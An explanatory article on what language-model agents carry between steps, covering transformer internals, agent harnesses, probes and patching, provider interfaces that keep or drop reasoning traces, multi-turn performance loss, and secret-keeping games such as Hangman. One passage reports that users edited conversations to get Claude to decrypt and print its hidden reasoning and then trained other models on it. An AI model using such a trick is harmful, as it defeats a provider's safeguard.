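# State and goals in language-model agents: what an agent carries from one step to the next

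## Language models, agents and the meaning of state

A language model is a computer program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Repeatedly picking a piece, adding it to the text and running the program again produces sentences, computer code or commands for other software. A language-model agent is a language model running in a loop with other software, which carries out the commands in the model's output, adds the results to the text and runs the model again. These agents repair programs, search the web and manage records, sometimes over hundreds of steps.

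An agent managing a warehouse's stock list may have to act at step 200 on something that happened at step 3. The model is the same fixed program at both steps and usually retains nothing from one run to the next. The agent's state is whatever carries information between steps. The term covers several different things, and a claim like "the agent keeps track of the stock" can be true of one but not another.

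### From text to the next token

Most language models today are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes how they work. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has 12 layers. Training sets the model's weights, which are numbers that stay the same while the model is in use. The numbers that the network computes from a particular input are called activations.

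Each layer does two jobs. Attention moves information between positions. At every position the network computes three vectors, a query, a key and a value; it compares the query with the keys at other positions, converts the matches into proportions that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions. In matrix form, with $d_k$ for the length of a key, this is

$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

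A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. The layer adds its result to the vector already there and does not overwrite it:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1}).$$

This running vector is the residual stream. Layers only add to it, so what an early layer contributes can still be available to a much later one.

In models that generate text, a mask blocks attention to later positions, so the activations at each position depend only on the token there and the tokens before it. The model converts the final vector at the last position into a score for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Software samples a token from this distribution, appends it to the input, and runs the model again. The context window limits how many tokens one call can involve, input and output together.

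Because of the mask, adding a token does not change the results at earlier positions. Serving software therefore stores the keys and values of past tokens and reuses them instead of recomputing them at each step. This key-value cache grows with the text, much as a memory would, but it contains only what the model could recompute from the same tokens. If the software deletes the cache, the model takes longer to produce the same distribution, apart from rounding differences.

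### The agent loop

An agent consists of a model and a harness, the ordinary program around the model that builds each prompt, runs the tools and stores the records. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's commercial programming agent. Suppose a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, facts about the computer such as the current folder, and the user's request. The model outputs a reasoning trace, which is text it generates before acting, and a tool call, here a shell command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, appends the reasoning, the call and the command's output to the old prompt, and runs the model on the extended prompt. The cycle ends when the model outputs a message to the user and no tool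 call.

Every new prompt thus begins with the entire previous prompt. The Codex team designed it this way so that the provider can reuse its earlier computation for the matching part. The team also keeps its requests "fully stateless" by sending the full history each time, so the provider doesn't need to store the conversation between calls. Before a long run fills the context window, the harness performs compaction, replacing the history with a shorter list of items meant to represent it. The model then works from that list.

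Researchers describe the same loop in terms from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from rewards. The command is an action, its output is an observation, and everything the actions can affect is the environment.

### State, memory and history

Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, write the general definition of state as

$$s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t),$$

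where $s_t$ is the state at time $t$, $x_t$ is the new input and $f$ is the rule that combines them. Take a stock count that starts at 12, loses 5 to a sale and gains 3 from a delivery. The rule is addition and the state runs 12, 7, 10. Anyone who knows the current count and the next event can work out the next count without knowing how the stock got there. That is the sense in which 10 is a state: it is a summary of the past which, together with the current input, fixes what comes next.

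A recurrent neural network implements this equation directly, updating a vector of fixed size as each input arrives. A transformer keeps the entire history within its window and, as Mozer and colleagues point out, often postpones selecting what matters until the moment of need. For the stock count both routes lead to the same number, because the repeated updates collapse into one formula over all the events:

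$$s_t = s_0 + x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_t.$$

Many other update rules, but not all, allow this kind of shortcut. A correct final answer therefore does not show whether the system kept a running count or added up a list at the end.

For agents there is a companion definition. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, start from the history $h_t$, the full sequence of situations and actions up to the present. (Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, uses observations in place of situations, for worlds that the agent sees only in part.) The agent's memory is some function of that history, $M_t = f(h_t)$, with a different $f$ from the one above, and the agent chooses its action from the memory and its goal alone. It follows that two histories $h$ and $h'$ which leave the same memory, under the same goal $g$, lead to the same distribution of actions:

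$$f(h) = f(h') \;\Rightarrow\; P(a \mid h, g) = P(a \mid h', g) \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

Whether a memory is sufficient depends on the task. A warehouse that started with 12 boxes, sold 5 and received 3 has the same count as one that started with 9 and received 1. An agent that remembers only the current count, 10, can still decide whether to reorder stock. But if it is asked how many boxes were sold, it must respond the same way in both cases, although the right answers are 5 and 0. *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) analyzes this problem for agents that compress their history into a written summary. Later decisions can't use anything the summary omits, and the agent's belief state (its probability distribution over the possible situations of the world) becomes a weighted average over every history that could have produced that summary.

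The definition of $M_t$ does not specify where the memory is kept. In Codex, $M_t$ is close to the complete history before compaction, and afterwards it is the replacement list plus whatever has happened since.

### One number in three places

In the warehouse example, ten boxes are on the shelf after the sale and the delivery. This is a fact about the environment, whether or not any agent has registered it. The transcript, which records instructions, actions and observations, contains the opening count and the two events but may not contain the number 10. A file may contain the note "10 in stock". The transcript and the file are both recorded state. While the model processes a prompt, its activations may also encode the count, meaning that the numbers in the residual stream at some position vary systematically with it.

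These facts can easily change independently of each other. If a worker takes a box without logging it, the shelf holds 9 while the transcript still implies 10. If compaction drops the events but keeps the note, the sales history is lost but the count remains. A note in a file has no effect on the model's output unless the harness puts the note into the prompt or a tool call opens the file. Activations are the shortest-lived of the three, because they arise during a call and the next call must recompute them from its prompt or fetch the equivalent keys and values from the cache.

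Researchers do not always mean the same thing by an agent's "state". *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) defines an agent's internal state at each time step as the residual stream at a chosen layer and the last token. That definition suits a study of what goes on inside a network, but it leaves out the agent's files. Two papers on "agent state" may well be about different things.

### Reading activations and changing them

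Anyone with access to the records can read a transcript or a file. Activations are long lists of unlabelled numbers, and finding a stock count in them takes special methods and access to the model's internals.

The most common method is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict some fact from the model's activations while the model stays frozen. For the stock count, a researcher would run the model on many transcripts with different counts, collect the activations at a given layer, train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies probes to language models in games with hidden information, such as private cards or an opponent's strategy. The probes take as input the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model produces its move. In the basic set-up, the model never receives the probes' predictions.

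A high score can mislead because the probe may have memorised which words go with which labels. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains the standard check, in which researchers assign random labels to words and train a second probe on those labels. If the second probe does about as well as the first, the score reflects the probe's capacity more than the content of the activations.

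Even a sound probe leaves what van Duijn and colleagues call the causal gap. It shows that information is present at some point in the network, and the network may make no use of it there. Closing the gap requires intervention. One option is to erase the direction in the activations that the probe has found and see whether performance falls. Another is activation patching, which takes three runs. A clean run uses the original input, say 12, minus 5, plus 3. A corrupted run uses an altered one, say 12, minus 5, plus 6, for which the right answer is 13. In the patched run the researcher feeds in the corrupted input again but replaces the activations at one place with those from the clean run, then measures how far the answer moves back towards 10:

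$$\text{Effect} = \frac{P(10 \mid \text{patched}) - P(10 \mid \text{corrupted})}{P(10 \mid \text{clean}) - P(10 \mid \text{corrupted})}.$$

If the probability of answering 10 is 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.7 in the patched run, the effect is (0.7 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1), or 0.75. A value near 1 means the patched activations were enough to restore the answer.

The information a probe can read from a model can differ widely from the information the model uses, at least in small models. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets. Nesting depth works much like a stock count, rising by one at each opening bracket and falling by one at each closing bracket. On the harder versions of the task, probes could read depth from the residual stream with a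 correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true depth, but erasing the depth direction did not reduce the model's accuracy. The model relied on attention from each closing bracket to its matching opening bracket. Blocking that connection lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.014 for a random connection. Depth may still play a role, because further interventions on queries and keys indicated that the depth and distance directions help determine where the attention goes.

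Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between what a probe can decode from a model's activations and what affects its answer. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer, which processes image patches as tokens, to count shapes. In the final layers, a probe on a patch containing a shape recovered the total count with over 90% accuracy, but transplanting that patch's activations into another run left the answer unchanged. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly, but transplanting a shape's activations from a two-shape image into a one-shape image changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though that shape was present in both images. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that by the final layers the count has already reached the separate token used to produce the answer, so the copies in other tokens are no longer needed.

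A language model is closer to a language-model agent than an image model or a bracket model is. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a probe that separates true from false statements in a language model's activations. The study broke the probe down into simpler features and switched groups of them off. The features that best matched the probe's direction were often not the ones that drove behaviour. Switching off features chosen for both their match and how strongly they were active changed the model's behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as choosing them by match alone.

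Patching identifies places that influence the output but does not reveal what they encode. In Huang and Chang's tests with three or four shapes, transplants often moved the answer only part of the way. A null result is also ambiguous, because a network may hold the same information in several places, so that disturbing one of them changes little. To argue that a model uses a count, researchers need a probe to show that the model encodes the count and an intervention to show that this encoding affects the output.

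### Three questions about a claim of state

One test of the claim that the warehouse agent maintains the stock count is whether the information is available to it. The count is available if the prompt contains the events or the note, or if a tool call can fetch them. Without these, the agent can still get the count from the environment by querying the stock database. If it can't do that either, it can place a correct order only by luck.

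An agent may carry the count forward in its note or recalculate it from the transcript at each step. A simple test is to change the note to 11 and leave the events alone. Orders that fit 11 suggest that the agent is using the note, while orders that fit 10 suggest that it is recalculating. An error in the note persists through every later step until something corrects it. A recalculation can fail at one step and succeed at the next, and it becomes impossible once the events have dropped out of the context window.

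To test whether the agent's action depends on the stock count, one can change the count, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the agent orders differently. Finding the figure 10 in the transcript, the note and the activations is not enough to show this dependence, because all three could contain it even if the agent reorders every Monday regardless of stock.

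## In what sense a language model is stateless

OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for developers, describes each request for text as "independent and stateless". It then recommends one of the company's interfaces because it is stateful. Both descriptions are correct, because the first is about the model and the second is about the service around it.

### The argument and its premises

The usual argument that a language model has no state runs as follows.

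1. The weights do not change while the model is in use.
2. The probabilities of the possible outputs depend only on the weights and the input of the present call.
3. Nothing that the network computes during a call survives the call.
4. Therefore the model has no state.

Van Duijn and colleagues describe a language model as a function from a prompt to an answer, $f(p) \rightarrow a$, with no variables that could accumulate history. For the second answer to take account of the first, someone has to include the first answer in the second prompt.

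Premise 1 holds for ordinary use. Developers sometimes retrain models on records of what agents did, and the new weights then retain some information from those runs, but this happens between versions.

Premise 2 is about probabilities, so it allows the same prompt to produce different text. Even at temperature 0, the setting at which software should always pick the most probable token, the output of hosted models varies somewhat, often because rounding can depend on how the server groups requests. This variation contains no information about earlier calls, so it is consistent with the premise.

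Premise 2 is true only if "input" means everything that reaches the network, rather than just the latest request. A developer can send OpenAI a single new question along with the identifier of the previous response, and the server then puts the stored conversation in front of the question. The answer therefore depends on that conversation as well as on what the developer just sent.

Premise 3 has an obvious exception, which is the output. Each new token joins the input, so if the model writes "12 − 5 = 7" and then adds 3, the written 7 serves as state within the call. Sampling can also create information that the prompt did not contain. Suppose two suppliers are equally good and the model picks one. The choice now exists in the output text, and if the harness discards that text, the next call may pick the other supplier. (Experiments in which a model has to choose a secret word and stick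 to it exploit exactly this.)

So the conclusion is right about the model alone, between calls. It does not extend to the model together with its transcript. Write $h_t$ for the transcript after step $t$, $x_t$ for the new observation and $y_t$ for the model's output. Then

$$y_t \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad h_t = (h_{t-1}, x_t, y_t),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the model with its fixed weights $\theta$. This is the general equation for state with some chance added. The rule never changes, but the transcript does, and the transcript affects what happens next.

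### Models with a recurrent state

In a standard transformer the cost of attention grows with the square of the text's length, and researchers are developing cheaper "linear" designs, as van Duijn and colleagues note. The simplest version removes the softmax from the attention formula. Leaving out the scaling factor, the result at position $t$ becomes

$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} v_i \,(k_i^{\top} q_t) = \Big(\sum_{i \le t} v_i k_i^{\top}\Big) q_t = S_t\, q_t, \qquad S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}.$$

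The network no longer has to compare the query with each earlier key separately. It can add every new key and value to one matrix $S_t$, which is the same size after 100,000 tokens as after ten. State-space layers similarly update a fixed-size vector at each token, typically shrinking the old contents a little before adding the new.

A model with such layers has a state in the plainest sense while it reads. Between calls the argument still applies, because $S_t$ normally starts from zero and the tokens then determine it completely. Sending the same tokens again rebuilds the same matrix. It would be different if a server kept the matrix and deleted the text. In general nobody could recover the tokens from $S_t$, so the model's behaviour would depend on something that no transcript contained. (How much a fixed-size state can keep track of is a separate matter.)

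### What interfaces keep between turns

A harness can send the full history with every request, as Codex does, or leave the history with the provider. OpenAI stores responses for 30 days by default, but also offers conversation objects without that limit. Google's *Interactions overview* describes a similar service for its Gemini models, which keeps records for 55 days for paying customers and one day for others. With server storage, the developer doesn't have to resend the text, but it still counts as input. In a chain of responses, OpenAI bills for all the earlier tokens again with each request.

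The stored history may not include everything that shaped the earlier answers. Google's service carries over inputs and outputs, but the system instruction, the list of tools, and settings such as temperature apply to only one request. If the warehouse agent's system instruction forbids orders above $10,000 and the harness sends it only once, the model does not receive the ban with the second request, even though it still receives the earlier conversation. OpenAI's top-level instructions also lapse after one request, while a developer's message in the first input stays in the chain.

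Interfaces have changed most in how they treat reasoning traces. In 2025, Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* said that the service automatically removed the reasoning from previous turns, so the model had no access to it later. As of June 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models* also described reasoning tokens as discarded between turns. For tool use, however, OpenAI advised developers to send back all the reasoning produced since the user's last message. With GPT-5.6 and newer models, developers can now choose whether the model receives reasoning from the current turn only or from all turns, according to the documentation of OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models.

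Providers usually return this reasoning encrypted, so the harness can store it and send it back but cannot read it. Google's *Gemini가 생각 중*, a Korean-language guide to Gemini's reasoning, tells developers who manage the history themselves to send back every block of reasoning unchanged.

Anthropic has the strictest rules. According to *Preserved thinking*, a guide to its current interface, a block of reasoning remains usable only if the system instruction, the tools and all earlier messages are unchanged since the model produced it. If the harness has edited any of them, the request can fail, or the developer can choose to have the affected blocks removed. The rule applies to all accounts using Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. For several other models, it applies to accounts opened since August 31, 2026. In a help article of the same name, Anthropic explains that users could edit the conversation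 before a block to get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning, and could then train other models on that reasoning.

### The replay test

Suppose the operators stop the warehouse agent after step 120 and shut down its process. On another machine, a fresh copy of the harness loads the saved transcript, rebuilds the prompt and calls the model. If the transcript is complete, the agent should carry on as if nobody had stopped it. More exactly, each possible next action $a$ should be as likely as before:

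$$P(a_{121} = a \mid \text{rebuilt}) = P(a_{121} = a \mid \text{uninterrupted}).$$

One run of each kind would show little, because two continuations of the uninterrupted agent could also differ from each other. A better test is to copy the situation at step 120 and continue it many times, both with the uninterrupted agent and with the rebuilt one. If 70 of 100 uninterrupted copies reorder stock and 68 of 100 rebuilt copies do, there is no sign of a difference. If only 30 of the rebuilt copies reorder, the saved record is missing something.

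The model, the sampling settings and the prompt must all be the same for the next action to match. The prompt includes tool descriptions, reasoning and labels that a saved chat log may leave out. OpenAI, for example, has a label that separates an agent's interim updates from its final answer, and losing it can make an agent stop early. The environment and the harness's own variables must also be the same for the rest of the run to match. The environment includes files, running programs and orders already on their way, and the harness's variables include any counter that triggers compaction.

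A rebuilt agent can easily fail the test if its earlier reasoning was discarded. For example, the original agent may have worked out at step 118 that a delivery was late but still coming, and decided not to reorder. If that conclusion appeared only in the reasoning trace, an agent rebuilt without the trace may order a second batch. The loss matters only if the uninterrupted agent would still have had the trace. If the interface drops old reasoning at each new turn, both agents could be missing it.

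If a worker corrects the stock list file while the agent is stopped, the rebuilt prompt is still identical, and so is the distribution of the next action. But the same action may now have a different result, and an order based on the old count in the transcript may be wrong.

A new model version is a different function, even if it receives a perfect copy of the transcript. It may also be unable to use part of that transcript. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 cannot read Claude Fable 5.1's reasoning, so Anthropic's service omits that reasoning when a run switches from Fable to Opus and restores it if the run switches back. Reasoning from the newest Claude models also works only in the account that produced it or a linked one. If someone moves a saved run to an unrelated account, the agent continues without its earlier reasoning, and no error message appears.

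An agent that passes the replay test can still have a lot of state. Passing means that whatever mattered to the agent's behavior was in the saved record, the environment or the unchanging programs, and not in the process that the operators shut down.

### One prompt or many turns

In a single call, a model gives the same distribution of outputs for an agent's transcript as for an identical text typed by a person. But an agent's own actions determine much of what it later reads. If it never queries the second warehouse, that warehouse's stock never enters the transcript. If it misreads 12 boxes as 2 and writes down the 2, the error is in the input to every later call. The harness also controls what the input includes, and it may keep outdated material. The developer crowecawcaw, in *Stateless LLMs and memory-mutating agents* (2025), describes agents whose transcripts still contain the old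 text of files that someone has since edited.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a model gets a task in pieces rather than all at once. They took 600 instructions for six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and school mathematics, and split each into short fragments. One problem asks how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message asks only how long he will take to get ready, and later messages give the number of snowballs he needs, how fast he makes them and how fast they melt.

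Each of 15 models received the tasks in three ways: as the original instruction, as a single message listing all the fragments, and as a conversation. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user in the conversations and revealed at most one fragment per turn. With ten runs per instruction, this came to more than 200,000 conversations.

Scores in the conversations were on average 39% lower than with the original instruction. When the model received the fragments in a single list, scores were 95.1% of those with the original, so the rewording explains little of the loss. If anything, the set-up favoured the conversations, because a model could attempt an answer at several turns and the conversation ended as soon as one was correct.

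In conversation, the models' reliability fell more than their ability. For each instruction, Laban and colleagues compared a model's better runs (the 90th percentile of its scores) with its worse ones (the 10th percentile). The better runs scored 16% lower in conversation, while the gap between better and worse runs more than doubled. Lowering the temperature helped little. With both the model and the simulated user at temperature 0, GPT-4o's gap was still around 30 points in conversation, compared with 2.8 when it received the full instruction at once.

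Laban and colleagues found that models did worse when the same information arrived in pieces because they often guessed at missing details, proposed a full solution too early and then relied on it. In a further test that supports this explanation, the simulated user ended the conversation by repeating all the fragments in one message, so the model had everything that the single list contained. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 76.6 with this recap, compared with 59.1 for the conversation without it and 90.9 for the list. The remaining gap of about 14 points can't be due to missing information, so it must come from the rest of the conversation, which includes the model's own earlier replies.

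*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of those replies directly. In finished conversations, the researchers replaced every reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations with five models, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, which recovers only about a seventh of the average loss from splitting the tasks. This small average change combines large effects in both directions. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the edit turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. It helped when the task was to call other software and hurt in programming, perhaps because earlier drafts of code are useful to build on.

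Some of those changes are probably due to chance, since failed runs sometimes succeed on a second try. Li and colleagues also reran 60 of their strongest single-reply edits at temperature 0, and only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs. They therefore added a control on 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, a small open model, in which the model wrote the final answer again from the unedited history. Replacing the replies still scored 0.358 higher than this control on a scale from 0 to 1. But most of these conversations had already gone badly, so the result is weak evidence about typical ones.

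The drop is smaller in newer models but has not disappeared. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the experiment in early 2026 with GPT-5 and later models and found an average drop of 33%. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10 to 20%. Among the models Li and colleagues tested, the drop ranged from 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. These are differences between scores on a scale from 0 to 1, so they are not directly comparable with the percentages.

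Real users also change their minds. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) built conversations in which the user adds details, corrects earlier ones and switches tasks, but ends up asking for exactly what the original benchmark asked. After six such changes, GPT-5.5's score fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on school mathematics. Its score on software repair fell from 86% to 80%, a difference of three tasks out of 50, and DeepSeek V3.2's did not fall. Programming agents can reread the files they are working on, which may explain the smaller drop, though the experiment did not test this.

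There is some dispute about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models can do the task but misjudge what the user wants. This fits the evidence on earlier replies, because a model can write a wrong guess about the user's wishes into a reply and later rely on it. The drop doesn't seem to be inherent in stateless models. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained models to respond to a split task as they would to the whole one, and the models then reached 92 to 100% of their single-prompt performance. These models were small, with 3 to 14 billion weights.

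### Whose state is it?

Some developers conclude that state belongs entirely to the software around the model. One of them, crowecawcaw, describes the model as a pure function and the continuity of a conversation as an illusion created by the surrounding program. The best argument for this view is that an agent's past can easily be changed without touching the model. Li and colleagues replaced a model's replies with a word it had never written, and the model continued from the false history. The same weights also serve many unrelated conversations at once. If the prompt is just an input, the harness needn't preserve it as a faithful record, and crowecawcaw proposes rebuilding it for every request with the current contents of the relevant files.

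Others treat the whole system as the agent. *Stateful Agents* (Kellogg, 2026) argues that an agent is defined by the information it has encountered, kept and forgotten. Kellogg's example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where agents with the same weights develop in different directions. Letta, a company that sells memory software for agents, gofurther and requires a stateful agent to turn past interactions into memories that change over time, so a stored message history is not enough. Van Duijn and colleagues compare an agent's records to the notebook in a 1998 argument by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Clark and Chalmers held that a notebook a person reliably consults can play the same role as biological memory, and should count as part of that person's thinking.

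The two sides agree on the facts and differ over what to call the agent. The first view is useful for debugging because it directs attention to the prompt, which people can inspect and edit, but it leaves too much out as a general account. A state determines what a system does next only together with a rule for using it. In an agent, the model supplies most of that rule, so the same transcript can lead to different actions under a different model. The model also writes much of the transcript, so it helps produce the state it later reads. With encrypted reasoning, the harness stores a part of the state that only certain models can use.

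## Private state and the Hangman problem

In a guessing game, one player thinks of a number between 1 and 100 and answers each guess with "higher" or "lower". Mozer and colleagues gave this role to Gemini 3 Fast. It answered "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and "higher" to 70, although no number is both below 41 and above 70.

A person in this role normally has private state, meaning information that the player has chosen and keeps but the visible conversation does not reveal. Gemini's contradiction suggests that it had no number. Consistent answers would not have shown that it had one, though, because a player without a number can avoid contradictions by making each answer fit the earlier ones.

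*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) makes this point with a thought experiment about twenty questions. A chatbot agrees to think of an object and answers yes-or-no questions about it but, according to the paper, never picks one at the start. Each answer rules out some objects, and when the player gives up, the chatbot names one that is still possible. If the player regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits the answers equally well. A person who had chosen an object at the start would name the same one both times.

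### Is there a word before the reveal?

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) turns the regeneration test into a stricter argument. Suppose a prompt tells a model to choose secretly among ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". Every run then has the same transcript, so the model assigns the same probabilities to everything that follows. If one run later names option 3 and another names option 7, the difference must have arisen after the model wrote "DONE", when the software sampled the final answer.

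Shkolnikov tried this with two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, and their answers were spread across the ten options. When the prompt instead stated that the secret choice was option 8, the models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability, so they could stick to a secret choice once it was in their input.

The argument rules out a choice that differs between runs with the same transcript, but a model could still represent the same word in every such run. Models can represent a word without writing it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), models told to think about a word while writing an unrelated sentence represented it more strongly in their activations than models told not to think about it. In some of them, including Claude Opus 4.1, the effect had faded by the final layer. The key-value cache can make such activations available to later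 turns, but the same transcript always produces the same activations.

In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) copied the conversation after every turn of a guessing game and asked the copy which target the model had selected. GPT-4o's reported target changed in every game, and when the targets were numbers, it changed on 43% of turns. A second model judged GPT-4o's visible answers and found no contradictions. Luo and colleagues conclude that the model's internal belief drifts. Shkolnikov objects that each probe adds text and prompts a new choice, so there may have been no earlier belief to drift. In Shkolnikov's own runs, similar drift appeared when no target had been chosen and almost vanished when the context contained a chosen target, which supports the objection.

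### The impossibility theorem

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the problem. In Hangman, the host picks a secret word and shows a blank for each letter. The player guesses letters, and the host either fills in the blanks where the guessed letter occurs or says that the word does not contain it.

In round $t$, the player sends message $x_t$ and the agent replies with $y_t$. The public history is $H_t = (x_1, y_1, \dots, x_t, y_t)$. The theorem uses four definitions.

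- A **public-only chat agent** chooses its reply from the public history and the new message alone: $y_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_{t-1}, x_t)$. The rule $\pi$ may involve chance.
- In a **private state interactive task**, the agent first privately chooses a secret $s$ from a set $D$. Each correct reply is then $R(s, H_{t-1}, x_t)$, where $R$ stands for the rules of the game.
- An agent has **hidden-state consistency** if, for some fixed secret $s$ in $D$, its reply in every round equals $R(s, H_{t-1}, x_t)$.
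- An agent has **public underdetermination** if at least one other secret also fits the public history, in every round before the rules single out the answer.

According to the theorem, no public-only chat agent can guarantee both properties. The proof goes as follows.

1. Suppose the board shows "a _ _ l e". The history fits at least two words, "apple" and "angle".
2. Some guess separates them. If the player guesses "p", the host must fill in two blanks for "apple" and must say there is no "p" for "angle".
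3. Consistency therefore requires one reply if the secret is "apple" and a different reply if it is "angle".
4. The agent has the same history and the same guess in both cases, so the probabilities of its replies are the same too.
5. A single distribution cannot produce one reply with certainty and also produce the other with certainty. Consistency must fail for at least one of the words.

Randomizing the agent's rule does not help, because the probabilities are the same in both cases. The agent could avoid the problem by writing the word into the conversation, but then the player would know it.

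### An agent that always plays "apple"

An agent that checks every guess against "apple" in every game bases its replies only on the public conversation, so it is a public-only chat agent. Its replies always match the rules for "apple", so it is consistent. When the board shows "a _ _ l e", the words "angle" and "ample" still fit, so the history does not determine the secret. The agent meets both conditions, so the theorem is false under the definitions as written.

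A slightly better agent can vary its word. It might count the letters in the player's opening message, take the word at that position in a fixed list, and repeat the calculation at every turn. This agent also meets both conditions.

The proof breaks down at step 3, which treats "apple" and "angle" as two secrets the agent might have. For the agent that always plays "apple", "angle" fits the history but was never a possible secret. The proof needs a further assumption: the secret must be able to vary while the transcript stays the same. Let $S$ be the secret, settled before the first reply. There must be a history $h$ after which at least two values of $S$ remain possible, and a message $x$ to which they require different replies. A public-only agent's reply cannot depend on $S$ except through $h$ and $x$, so its chance of replying correctly is

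$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid h, x)\, P(R(S,h,x) = y \mid h) \;\le\; \max_y P(R(S,h,x) = y \mid h) \;<\; 1.$$

If "apple" and "angle" are equally likely, the agent can answer a guess of "p" correctly at most half the time. Baldelli and colleagues may have had this in mind, since the agent in their task must "choose" a secret and they conclude in their proof that consistency fails "for some secret". But their definitions do not require the choice to depend on anything outside the transcript.

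With the assumption added, the theorem specifies more exactly when an agent needs memory. The agent must store a secret that it could not work out again, such as the result of a random draw. It does not need to store a secret that follows from its fixed program and the transcript, because it can recompute that secret each turn. But such a secret is predictable. Anyone who has played the "apple" agent once knows its word, and anyone who knows the letter-counting rule can work out the word from the opening message. Adding a secret key to the rule would prevent this, but the key would be stored information that the player cannot see.

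Real models strongly favour certain words, so they somewhat resemble the "apple" agent. When Baldelli and colleagues asked models to reveal their secret words, GPT-OSS 120B most often said "planet" and Qwen3 235B most often said "apple".

### Consistent play without a secret

*Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) describes a host that, unlike the agent that always plays "apple", has no definite secret and still never contradicts itself. The game is Bulls and Cows, in which the secret is a number with five different digits. After each guess, the host says how many digits are correct and in the right place, and how many are correct but in the wrong place. There are 27,216 possible numbers.

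At each turn, the "superposition host" picks a number at random from those that fit its earlier answers, answers as if that were the secret, and then forgets it. Some number always fits all its answers, so after the game it too seems to satisfy hidden-state consistency, even though it never fixed a number in advance. In simulations, players needed an average of 5.92 guesses against both this host and an honest one, so the outcomes of the games cannot show whether the host had a secret. A dishonest host can exploit this by always giving the answer that leaves the most numbers possible, which raised the average to 8.37 guesses.

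Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, propose a test based on probabilities. They tell a model to think of a number from 1 to 10 and then, in separate trials, ask whether it is 1, whether it is 2, and so on. If the model fixes a number $S$ before the question and answers truthfully, the chances of "yes" must add up to one:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes} \mid \text{"is it } i\text{?"}) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} P(S = i) = 1.$$

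Eleven of the 17 models tested, all from 2024 and 2025, had a sum of 0.05 or less because they almost always said no. Such a model cannot have been answering truthfully about a fixed number. A sum near one is much weaker evidence, because an agent that says yes only to 7 every time would have a sum of exactly one, and so would the superposition host, which says yes to each of the ten numbers a tenth of the time. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a sum of 1.085, but more than half of that came from saying yes to 7 in 60.5% of trials. Its sum was 2.18 with numbers from 1 to 3 and 0.08 with numbers from 1 to 20.

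Long games are harder for a host without a secret, because each new answer has to fit all the earlier ones. Huang and colleagues asked up to 250 questions comparing a hidden object with others, such as whether it was heavier than a cat. GPT-4o finished 13.5% of games without a contradiction. When the prompt named the object at every step and listed the correct rankings, it still finished only 27.5% without one. Huang and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the missing object, but most of the contradictions must therefore have another cause, such as errors in comparing objects.

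### Forked conversations

Baldelli and colleagues avoid much of this ambiguity by forking the conversation into several copies after four turns. In one copy, they ask the agent to reveal its secret word. In each of the others, they ask whether the secret is a particular candidate. The five candidates all fit the game so far, and one is the word the agent revealed. The agent counts as consistent if it says yes to that word and no to the other four, and did not give the word away earlier.

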